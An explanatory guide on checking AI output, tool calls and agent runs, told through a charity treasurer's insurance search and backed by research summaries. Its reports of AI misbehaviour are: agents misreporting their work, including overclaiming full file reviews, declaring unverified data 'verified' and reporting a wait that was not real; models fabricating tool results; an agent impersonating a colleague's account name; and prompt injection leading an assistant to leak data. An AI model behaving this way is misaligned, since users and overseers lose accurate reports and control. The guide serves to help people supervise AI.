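The comparison table has nine cells that need checking, three for each quote.

| Column | What to check it against | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly price | The total payable on the quote | A monthly price, last year's price, missing tax or fees, another insurer's price, swapped digits |
| Excess | The part of the quote or policy that lists the excess for each type of claim | One figure where there should be several |
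| Main exclusions | The full policy wording | An exclusion that the table omits |

The treasurer can check the prices in a minute or two. Checking the exclusions takes much longer, and a mistake there could be the most expensive. The model was given only the quotes, so even an accurate table will omit any restriction that appears only in the policy wording. Searching each policy for "volunteer", "vehicle", "food" and "hired" would be a sensible start, and the treasurer should also confirm that each quote includes the public liability cover that the hall's owner requires. A cell marked "not stated" needs a search too, because the model may have overlooked the information.

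If there isn't time to check every cell, the ones to check are those that could change the decision. People naturally check the quote they are about to accept, but a cell that ruled out another quote deserves the same attention. If the treasurer rejected the cheapest quote because of a £1,000 excess, an error in that cell would have removed the best option before anyone looked at it properly.

Lijo tested checking on a similar document, a brief with nine figures from three companies' accounts. Some drafts contained one wrong figure, such as one from an earlier period or with two digits swapped. The checker was a language model (Claude Sonnet 5.5) that could look up each figure in the original accounts. When the instructions gave the true rate of faulty drafts, 30%, no errors got through. When they gave a rate of 3%, the checker looked up about seven fewer figures, and 22.5% of the briefs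 still had an error after checking. The checker corrected the error whenever it looked up a line that exposed it.

The experiment did not test people, who get bored and misread things, but it is a useful warning that q depends on whether the checker looks as well as on how well it recognises errors. The checker stopped looking even though it could still recognise errors as well as before. A treasurer might also stop looking after two or three good tables.

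The treasurer shouldn't ask the model that made the table to check it, either. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers planted errors in a table of data extracted from publications and asked a model to review it. The model confirmed nine of ten wrong dates and missed swapped columns and swapped rows, sometimes citing page numbers for text that wasn't there. Newer models may well do better, but the treasurer would still have to open the quotes to see whether the model's review was right.

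### How often people find the errors

In a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans, about three-quarters of those who answered the question said they checked AI output at least some of the time (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*). Some people adjust their checking to the stakes, roughly in line with the formula. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a quarter of participants said they decided whether to check based on the consequences an error would have for them, while 11% never checked.

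Users often check outputs only lightly. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people about AI-assisted programming. Only 25% read every line before running the code, and 26.7% used unit tests, which test small parts of a program separately. All but one had at some point accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Those who read more carefully reported this less often, though the survey can't show that the reading was the reason. Among scientists who described how they evaluate AI-written code in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), 52.8% mentioned running it, but only 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% a review by another person. Running a program easily reveals a crash, but it may not reveal that an average leaves out half the data.

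Surveys can't measure q, the share of faulty outputs that users catch, because people can only report the errors they eventually found. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British family doctors who use AI to write up consultations, 44% of 141 doctors said they found errors in 10–30% of the documentation. That range is closer to p times q than to p, the share of outputs that contain errors. If a doctor finds errors in 20% of notes and catches 70% of the faulty ones, nearly 29% of the notes actually contain errors.

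Some studies do compare the checked work with a known answer. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and other healthcare, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. That is a q of almost 0.9, so careful checking can work very well, at least for this kind of document. The review also warns that omissions are harder to spot, for the same reason as in the summary of an unread report.

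Dell'Acqua and colleagues got a much less encouraging result in a study of consultants. They deliberately chose a business problem that looked ordinary but that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants working alone took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some advice on prompting took 26.2 minutes, but only 60% were right. Re-analysing the study, Lijo calculates that using the model saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to correct, which is unlikely for most business advice. The model was an early one and the task was unusually hard for it, so errors are probably much less common on ordinary work today. The result is still good evidence that professionals can fail to notice when a fluent draft is wrong.

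People's working habits give some clues to who will miss errors in a draft. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 77 people took a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip with a model that the researchers had supplied with plausible misinformation. Those who relied on it too much tended to skip the initial reading and copy whole paragraphs, and they accepted false statements even after hesitating over them. The more careful users made sure they understood the task first.

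The user also needs to understand the subject. Students in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) often didn't know enough about complex code to find the errors in it, so reading it more slowly wouldn't have helped them much. These errors appeared only when the program ran.

### What delegation does to the checker

If q depends on knowledge, delegating a task could gradually make the user worse at checking it. Bainbridge described a similar problem with automation in 1983. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) report the best experiment on this problem with language models, which they ran at Anthropic and through its fellowship programme.

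One experiment involved 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio as fast as they could. A randomly chosen half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point scale, a statistically significant gap. (The paper reports this as 17%, but it is closer to 15%.) The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. Everyone in it finished the second task, though, while four people in the other group ran out of time.

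The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code, the skill that a checker needs most. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to solve them. But the gap was smallest on reading code, which is also part of checking, so the effect on q is less certain than the overall score suggests.

When q falls from 0.7 to 0.5, the total in the formula rises only from 23.8 to 27 minutes if a missed error wastes 100 minutes, but from 137.8 to 217 if it wastes 2,000. Lost skill also increases d, because someone out of practice takes longer to do the work by hand. If d rose from 60 minutes to 240, delegating the high-stakes table would be the better choice under the formula, even though the check had become worse. A user might therefore make the right choice each time and still end up much more exposed to errors than when they started.

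There is much less evidence for a lasting decline. The programmers were learning something new and took the quiz right afterwards, so the experiment shows that they learned less, not that they lost a skill they already had. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found a change in practice style between groups of people training for elite performance, but its data can't show that AI caused the change. In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Goedecke questions some readers' conclusion that Shen and Tamkin's paper proves AI makes people slower and less capable.

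Their own results suggest that the effect on learning depends on how people use the assistant. Four participants who left all the coding to it averaged 39% on the quiz. Two who had it write the code and then asked questions until they understood the result averaged 86%, and took about four and a half minutes longer than the first group. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are very small and people chose their own approach, so perhaps the more curious programmers would have done well anyway. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that using AI always prevents learning.

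Better models could also make up for weaker checking. If q fell to 0.5 but p halved to 0.1, the expected total time with the larger loss would be 116 minutes, less than the original 137.8. But the remaining errors may be harder to find than the old ones, because a model that no longer makes obvious mistakes leaves mostly subtle ones for the user to catch.

Some practice without AI is probably worth the time. Before asking for the table, the treasurer could fill in the row for one quote by hand, which would take about 20 minutes if all three take an hour. Comparing that row with the model's version would give a first impression of how often the model gets a cell wrong. The treasurer would also know where insurers put their exclusions before checking the other two quotes.

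## Tool-mediated interaction: the user checks what the tools did

The treasurer copies the three checked quotes into a spreadsheet with a built-in AI assistant and clicks "Find another quote". A fourth row appears, with a premium of £410 a year and a link to the insurer's website. The broker's cheapest quote was £580, so the new one looks like a bargain.

The treasurer supplied the quotes for the earlier comparison table, but this time the application chose where to look, fetched a price and wrote it into the charity's file. The treasurer has to find out what the assistant had access to and what it did, because even a careful reading of the new row won't show whether the price is for the right policy or whether the assistant changed anything else in the spreadsheet.

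### From the click to the spreadsheet

The request goes through five steps:

1. The treasurer clicks the button.
2. The application puts together a prompt from the developer's instructions, the charity's saved settings and the contents of the spreadsheet. The treasurer doesn't see it.
3. The model's response contains a tool call, which names a price-lookup tool and fills in the insurer, the type of organisation and the amount of cover.
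4. The application runs the tool, which returns a price and the address of a web page.
5. The model writes a new row from that result, and the application adds it to the spreadsheet.

An error at any point after the click could produce the same £410.

### Hidden prompts, wrong inputs and invented tools

The prompt may include a default setting that suits most customers but not this charity. It may also include an instruction that seems sensible but works badly. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, gave four models tools that never returned usable data. They compared a plain system prompt with one that added an instruction to base the answer on the value from the tool. The instruction made invented or garbled values more common with all four models, by 5.5 to 17.5 percentage points.

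The model can also fill in the tool call wrongly. If it enters the wrong town or too little cover, the tool accepts the input and returns a correct result for that input, but not the one the user needed. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) measured the effect by running the same task twice with the same model. In one run, the test software replaced one input in the first tool call with a valid but wrong one, such as Manchester instead of London.

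Across 1,085 pairs of runs with seven models, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Where the tool calls ran without errors, the increase was 44.7 percentage points. The models could have detected that the results were for the wrong city but often didn't. The 52.4% is high partly because the models were older and the test software never gave them the names of the tools' inputs, so the increase is more informative than either percentage alone.

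Gurram also had three language models judge the same answers, and their judgments showed an increase of only 2.5 points. The models had a description of each task but not the correct data. Similarly, a treasurer looking at a plausible new row knows what the task was but doesn't have the correct data to compare it with.

Sometimes a model calls a tool that doesn't exist, or uses one that can't do the job. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) call this tool hallucination in *The Reasoning Trap*, though Mitchell and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include wrong inputs and misreported results. Yin and colleagues wrote requests that each needed one of 296 tools, then withheld that tool. In one test the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In both tests, the right response was to admit that the request was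 impossible.

| Model | Hallucination with no tool, without and with added reasoning | Hallucination with an irrelevant tool, without and with added reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8%, 74.3% | 54.7%, 78.7% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.5%, 96.3% | 99.7%, 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1%, 5.4% | 36.2%, 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.1%, 8.8% | 46.6%, 50.7% |

"Added reasoning" means the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, either because of extra training or because someone turned that mode on. The rate rose in every comparison, though some increases were small. For Qwen3-32B with an irrelevant tool, the difference was about 12 requests out of 296, which could easily be chance.

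A training experiment gives better evidence. Training Qwen2.5-7B to reason before using tools raised its rate with no tool available from 34.8% to 90.2%. The same training without the reasoning step raised it only to 41.4%.

Explicitly telling the model not to use unavailable tools lowered the rate only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on examples of honest answers lowered it to 55.8%, but the model's score on ordinary tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34. All of these models are small and open, and each test involved a single step, so we can't infer from these rates how often current commercial products make this mistake.

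An invented tool call may do no harm, because an application can't run a tool that doesn't exist, but it becomes dangerous when the model also invents the result. Asked for the time in a particular village, a model might make up both a clock function and the time. Gurram found that in 0% to 42.5% of cases, depending on the model, the answer reported tool results even though no tool had run. This was largely due to a fault in the test software, which accepted a tool call and a final answer in the same response and never ran the call.

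### Results that are old, missing or misreported

A search tool can work correctly and still return an outdated page. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, says many answers were accurate, but the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current. They also gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. An out-of-date answer may come from an old web page or from the model's training, and the user often can't tell which.

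Tools can also fail without reporting it. Sethi and colleagues tested this with requests to fictional company systems, such as one for a bank balance. When the tool returned an explicit error, Gemini 2.5 Flash never invented a value or gave a false reason for not having one. When the tool reported success but had blanked out the value, the model did one of these 45.3% of the time. It did so 18.6% of the time with out-of-date or expired data, and 14.1% of the time across all eight kinds of failure.

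The researchers then required the model to start each answer with a line stating whether the tool had returned a usable value. The overall rate fell to 0.87%. Every tool result in the experiment was unusable, so the experiment can't show how often this line would lead a model to reject good data. But the line is easy to add, and developers seem to need it, because none of the nine agent frameworks that Sethi and colleagues examined included instructions for the model on what to do when a tool fails.

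How the application delivers a result can also affect the model's answer. To save tokens, some applications store a long result in a file and let the model look up parts of it. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) reports that, with this setup, some models answered from a different file instead of the report they had just received.

The assistant's own summary is a poor guide to what its tools did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents built on twelve models to review sets of files. Coding agents choose their own sequence of tools, but an assistant in a spreadsheet also reports on its own work. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent didn't open every file, even though seeing one distinctive line of a file counted as opening it. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a complete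 review in its final answer or didn't mention the unopened files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

### What a citation proves

The link beside the £410 is useful only if the linked page supports the figure. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC ran one of the largest tests of this. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 news questions in May and June 2025. Their journalists then rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages.

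They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy problems at 20%. Some answers cited pages that didn't contain the claim, and some gave links that didn't exist. Perplexity listed nine sources for an answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico but referred to only three. The unused ones included articles about first-class train seats and a mumps outbreak. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called such references "ceremonial citations".

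Gemini accounts for much of the total. It had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall sourcing figure would have been about 18%. The broadcasters had also asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' material where possible, which the EBU thinks may have prompted some of Gemini's false attributions. The raters also had a stake in the results, since their employers want more control over how AI companies use their work.

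In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51% to 37% since its earlier study. In July 2026, the EBU was still citing the 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Full Fact's daily test is the nearest thing to a follow-up, and it also found that chatbots attributed claims to sources inconsistently. But it used different questions and criteria, so comparing its results with the 2025 figures won't show whether citations have improved.

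Most users don't check the citations in an answer. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, and people may well overstate this in surveys. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) recorded what people did. In March 2024, 303 participants each asked ten questions of their own and rated how much they trusted the answers. They checked a citation in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or just under 10%, and 42.1% of those who saw citations checked at least one. Pointing at a citation displayed its web address, so even fewer people may have read the source.

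Citations made people trust the answers more, even when the researchers had taken the links from someone else's question, though these random links earned less trust than relevant ones. In both cases, ChatGPT had written the answer before the software attached any links, so the citations can't have made it more accurate. Five citations produced no more trust than one, though people were more likely to check them.

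People who checked citations trusted the answers less. They may have checked because they already had doubts, or the sources may have disappointed them, but the experiment can't show which.

### Tools that read and tools that write

A price lookup only reads data, so if it goes wrong, the treasurer has a bad figure but nothing else changes. Reading still carries some risk, because a search sends its terms to another company, and those terms might include details of a claim.

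A tool that writes changes something, and how much the change matters depends largely on whether anyone can undo it. The treasurer can delete the new row, and can recover an overwritten cell if the spreadsheet keeps old versions. Nobody can take back an email that has given an insurer the charity's claims history. The assistant's yearly renewal setting also counts as writing because it spends money, and getting that money back would depend on the insurer.

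Undoing a change also requires someone to notice it in time. Mitchell and colleagues warn that agents can edit or delete files silently. If the assistant replaced a formula with a number while adding the row, the treasurer can restore the formula in seconds. But if the trustees have already chosen a policy using the wrong total, restoring the formula won't undo their decision.

To check a write, the treasurer has to look at what the tool was supposed to change. Similarly, in tasks such as booking an appointment, Gurram's scoring software compared the changes actually made with the ones the task required, so an answer that reported a booking that never happened counted as wrong. For the treasurer, this means opening the spreadsheet's version history, the folder of sent emails or the account with the insurer. The message "I've added a new quote" could be true and still not mention the lost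 formula.

The user also benefits from checking what the assistant can access before using it, because of the risk of prompt injection. This is an attack that hides instructions in content the system reads, such as a web page, an email or a document. The model receives those instructions in the same context as the user's request and may follow them. If attacked this way, an assistant that can only look up prices and add rows might enter a false figure. One that can also read the charity's email and send messages could give away private information. A treasurer who wants only prices has no reason to connect the email account.

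### Showing sources and steps

*Interaction with LLM-Based Systems* recommends that applications with more autonomy and tool use show their plans, tool calls and intermediate results without overwhelming the user. The evidence for this advice is uneven. In the earlier experiment on AI-generated answers, passages from the source sped up checking. They are probably more useful than a bare link because the user doesn't have to search a whole page.

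A visible tool status can also help, and the application can read it automatically. In the experiments by Sethi and colleagues, at least 99.7% of answers marked as failed lookups were honest about the failure, while almost half of the answers that left out the required status line contained an invented or unusable value. An application could therefore withhold any row without a status line from the treasurer.

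Some automatic checks are less useful. Gurram tested a monitor that withheld answers when the record of tool calls looked suspicious. It reduced wrong answers, but no more than withholding the same number of answers at random would have.

It's less clear how much a full log of tool calls helps an ordinary user. PromptChainer lets people open every intermediate result, but they may not. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents produce steps faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. The treasurer's request involved one lookup, so a log would be short enough to read. If the assistant had made 200 lookups, a list of the inputs it used and the cells it changed would be more practical to check.

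### Tracing the £410 premium

If the spreadsheet assistant does keep a log, the treasurer can work backwards from the suspicious figure, looking for the earliest step that went wrong.

The log shows that the lookup ran and returned £410, so the model didn't invent the price or copy it wrongly. If the lookup had returned £510, the treasurer could have stopped checking and corrected the cell.

The linked page also lists £410 and is dated this month, so the citation is genuine and the source is current. But the page lists that price for £1 million of public liability cover, while the broker's three quotes are for £5 million, the amount the hall's owner requires.

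The amount in the tool call was £1 million, which matches the prompt. If the prompt had contained £5 million, the mistake would have been the model's. But the application fills in £1 million for every small charity unless someone changes it, and the treasurer has never opened the settings page.

So the model and the lookup tool both worked correctly, and the error came from a hidden default. Typing the right price into the cell would fix this row, but the next search would repeat the mistake. The treasurer changes the setting to £5 million and runs the search again. The premium is now £655, £75 more than the broker's cheapest quote.

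Without a log, the treasurer could still have opened the link, noticed the £1 million and rejected the quote. But no one could have told whether the model had made a one-off mistake or the application would do the same thing every time.

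## Agentic workflows: the user sets goals and supervises

The corrected search found nothing cheaper than the broker's £580 quote, so the treasurer tells an agent, "Find us equivalent cover for less than £580 a year and switch us over." Until now the treasurer has chosen each step, even when software carried it out, but here the model chooses the steps. The treasurer has to decide what the agent may do, supervise the run and find out afterwards what happened.

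### The agent loop

A run has six parts, and the agent usually goes through the middle ones many times:

1. Goal: the model receives the treasurer's request, the developer's instructions and a list of tools.
2. Plan: the model writes out some steps, such as reading the current policy, finding insurers and requesting quotes. Some agents show this plan to the user.
3. Action: the model's output contains a tool call, and the software runs it.
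4. Observation: the result, perhaps an insurer's quote form, goes into the context.
5. Revision: the model adjusts the plan. If the form asks for the charity's income, the agent now has to find the accounts.
6. Stop: the run ends when the model's output declares the job finished or asks a question, when a limit runs out, or when the user interrupts.

Because of the fifth part, the agent may be following a different plan at eleven o'clock from the one the treasurer read at ten.

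Agents can also fail to stop. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some files were. The agent changed the name on the account it was logged in to to "Alex Turner", then sent the question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended with none of the work done and the account still under the wrong name.

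### Fixed workflows and agents

A developer could automate much of the treasurer's search without an agent. In a fixed workflow, the developer sets the steps in advance: get quotes from five named insurers, extract the excess from each quote, sort the quotes by price and email the treasurer. A language model might extract the excesses, but its output doesn't determine which step comes next.

The difference matters when something unexpected happens, such as one insurer adding a question about whether volunteers deliver food. The fixed workflow will probably stop with an error or skip that insurer. An agent can look for the answer and carry on, which is better than an error if the answer is right but much worse if the model makes it up.

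A developer can test each step of a fixed workflow before anyone uses it, but nobody can list an agent's steps beforehand, so the user has to do more of the checking. Wang and colleagues cite Agentless, a fixed workflow for repairing software, as evidence that simpler control is sometimes preferable. If the charity compared the same five insurers every year, a fixed workflow would probably suit it better than an agent.

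### The user's jobs

Before the run, the user sets the goal and the limits. Wang and colleagues write a task as

S = (G, I, A, B)

where G is the outcome, I is the set of conditions that must hold throughout, A is the set of actions the agent may take, and B is the budget. The treasurer's one-sentence request covers only part of G. A fuller version would be:

- Outcome: a policy with £5 million of public liability cover that includes meal deliveries in volunteers' own cars, for less than £580 a year.
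- Conditions: the charity has cover every day, and every answer on a form comes from its records.
- Permitted actions: searching the web, reading policies and filling in quote forms. The agent must ask before it sends the claims history, pays for anything or cancels anything.
- Budget: two hours, and no spending without approval.

An agent that gets a £500 policy by leaving an old claim off the form has achieved the outcome but broken a condition. Wang and colleagues also allow for safe termination, where the agent stops without finishing or hands the problem to a person. The treasurer's instructions should allow this, since there may be no equivalent policy for less than £580.

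The user should decide separately what the agent can access, because written limits work only if the model follows them. The treasurer should keep the charity's card details from the agent and think carefully before giving it a login for the current insurer's website, because that login may let the agent cancel the policy.

During the run, the user reads the plan, follows progress and interrupts if necessary. A plan may leave out a necessary step, such as reading the current policy, without which the agent can't determine what "equivalent" means. To follow progress, the treasurer should check the quotes obtained and the facts the agent has relied on, because status messages can keep appearing even when no work is getting done.

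Afterwards, the treasurer inspects the policy document, the bank statement and the insurer's account, and looks for anything the agent left behind, such as a half-finished application to another insurer. Generic checks may not be enough. Wang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing defects, because their generic checks couldn't expose the particular fault. The treasurer is much more likely to find a problem by asking "Are we covered if a volunteer hits a cyclist while delivering lunch?" than by asking "Does this policy look all right?"

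### How errors accumulate

A task that needs 100 independent steps succeeds only 37% of the time, even if each step is 99% reliable (0.99¹⁰⁰). The chance of success falls below half at 69 steps.

Catching errors improves this a lot. If each step goes wrong with probability e, and the agent or the user immediately repairs a share c of the errors, then over N steps

P(success) = (1 − e(1 − c))ᴺ

With e = 0.01 and c = 0.5, the task succeeds 61% of the time (0.995¹⁰⁰). With c = 0.9, it succeeds 90% of the time. In this formula, repairing half the errors raises the success rate as much as making half as many.

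Treating the steps as independent is a simplification, though, because an early mistake can affect later ones. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model's accuracy fell after researchers put wrong outputs into its history. They also report that one coding agent's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. That comparison is weaker evidence, since a difficult edit is more likely to fail twice even if the first failure did no damage.

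An error also doesn't have to ruin a run immediately. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated or beyond repair. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. Without any recovery, about 11% of runs avoid permanent failure for 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, the figure rises to about 60%. Halving the rate of new errors instead would raise it only to about 31%. The values are invented, but they show why an agent that regularly checks its work can do better than one that makes fewer mistakes but never checks for them.

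### Does the risk change as a run goes on?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that a constant risk of failure could explain how agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer, with length measured by the time a person would need. Doubling a task's length would then square the probability of success, so an agent that succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks would succeed at 64% of two-hour tasks. Ord thought this pattern suggested that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

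Ord has since changed his mind. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) quotes his later conclusion that the risk systematically declines as a task goes on. Such a decline would help anyone planning a long run, but Zhao proves that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't establish it.

The reason is that tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of them have a 1% risk of failure at each step and the other half 10%. The average risk at the start is 5.5%. After 20 steps, most runs of the harder tasks have failed, so the average risk among the runs still going is about 2.2%, even though the risk for each task hasn't changed.

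Zhao also tested whether a step gets harder when it is part of a longer task. In four preregistered experiments with two open models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to explain the largest part of the drop. The tasks were artificial, so the results can't be used to estimate how much harder an insurance search becomes when it's longer. They are still a reason to split a long job into shorter runs, if the user can check the result of each one.

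### Evidence that agents leave unused

Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems to see how errors develop. In the larger of their two collections, the first error behind the failure typically came 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of all the failed runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run ended, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. In one case, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

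An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but none of the responses fully removed the error. The agents typically changed the next action but kept the assumption that had caused the error, so the same problem came back in another form.

The sample contains only failures and leaves out runs in which an agent noticed and fixed a mistake, so the percentages can't be used to estimate how often agents recover. A language model also assigned the labels, and nobody checked whether humans agreed with them. The pattern is still useful to the treasurer when deciding how to interrupt the agent. "Try another insurer" changes the agent's next action, while "We do deliver meals, so recheck every quote you've already considered" also corrects the false assumption behind its earlier work.

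Starting again with the same instructions often won't help. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agents would probably have repeated it.

### How people supervise agents in practice

The most detailed public data on supervision come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It combines records from the coding agent Claude Code with a sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' software made through Anthropic's public API.

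Anthropic measured the length of turns in Claude Code. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

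The rise was steady and didn't jump when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that better models weren't the only cause, and suggests that experienced users were trusting the agent with more ambitious work. That may be true, but the number of users was also growing fast, and a change in who used the product could move the extreme values in either direction.

People gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

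The agent also stopped on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
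| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Questions like these help because the user doesn't have to notice the problem first. The treasurer could easily miss a wrong answer on a form but would have no trouble answering a direct question about deliveries. An agent that confidently misreads the form, though, will carry on without asking. Anthropic acknowledges that its agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

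In the sample of tool calls, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% (about 8,000) appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a run of 100 tool calls would have about a 55% chance of including at least one. The actual chance varies by task. An agent editing test code might never take an irreversible action, while switching an insurance policy involves several.

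### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) examines how users and the agent divided the work in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, run by around 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or the agent.

On average, users made about 70% of planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, but only about 20% of execution decisions, such as which files to change. A typical session had about four rounds, and each prompt led to around ten actions on average. A prompt typically led to about five actions for novices and 12 for experts.

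Expertise here means knowledge of the particular task. An accountant who has never programmed can count as an expert if they know exactly which rules a bookkeeping script has to follow. Novices' sessions reached "verified success" 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% of sessions with users rated intermediate or higher. A session counted as a verified success only if the user was judged to have achieved their aim and there was firm evidence, such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation.

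The two ratings aren't fully independent. The model rated expertise partly by what users asked the agent to verify, and users who ask for tests are also more likely to leave evidence of success. But the gap remained on a looser measure that didn't need such evidence, with 77% of novice sessions achieving at least partial success, compared with 91–92% of the others. The comparison also accounted for the type of work, its estimated value and several other differences, so knowledge of the subject probably helps. It may still matter less than the raw gap suggests, because the model could have rated users as less expert when their sessions went badly.

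Knowledge also seems to help when things go wrong. In sessions with clear signs of trouble, novices still achieved at least partial success 60% of the time, compared with 80–81% for users rated intermediate or above. Novices gave up before the agent wrote any code in 19% of their troubled sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. The treasurer may therefore benefit more from an hour learning about exclusions than from an hour learning how agents work.

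Both studies cover only Anthropic's models, and models assigned most of the labels. Manual checks showed that the February study's model sometimes labeled a person as involved when no one was, so the 73% is best read as an upper limit. Claude Code users mostly write software, which is easier to test than an insurance policy, and software also accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in the API sample. Neither study could track the work after the session.

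Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 agent systems in use across 26 fields, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. This fits Anthropic's finding that most turns are short.

Agents now seem to run for longer. In *Running auto mode in production*, on Anthropic's product blog, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions under its new default setting, in which software reviews each action instead of asking the user. We can't multiply the 45-second median by nine, because the February study may not have counted a pause for permission as the end of a turn. The new default also makes the earlier approval figures out of date, since users in that study had to turn on automatic approval themselves.

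### Does more interruption mean more monitoring?

Anthropic interprets the rise in both automatic approval and interruptions as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users check each action before the agent takes it, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, the higher interruption rate reflects active monitoring.

The reasons for the interruptions, which Anthropic used its model to infer from the sessions, offer some support. About a third of interruptions supplied missing context or a correction, and it's hard to correct an agent without having read some of its work. But another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and a user can often notice that an agent is slow without knowing whether its work is good.

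Comparing interruptions per turn is also misleading if experienced users' turns last longer, because there is more time to interrupt each one. Suppose a new user's average turn lasts one minute and an experienced user's lasts two. Interruption rates of 5% and 9% per turn would then be 5% and 4.5% per minute, so the experienced user would interrupt slightly less often per minute.

Automatic approval could itself raise the interruption rate. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one when the agent asks, but someone who uses automatic approval has to interrupt. The same person could therefore make fewer corrections overall and still interrupt more. Two further explanations from Anthropic are that experienced users may take on harder tasks and that the default settings pushed new users towards approving each action. People who dislike supervising agents may also have stopped using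 the product before they reached 750 sessions.

Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Intervening less may have been sensible if the agent was making fewer mistakes, so the number of interventions is a poor measure of the quality of supervision.

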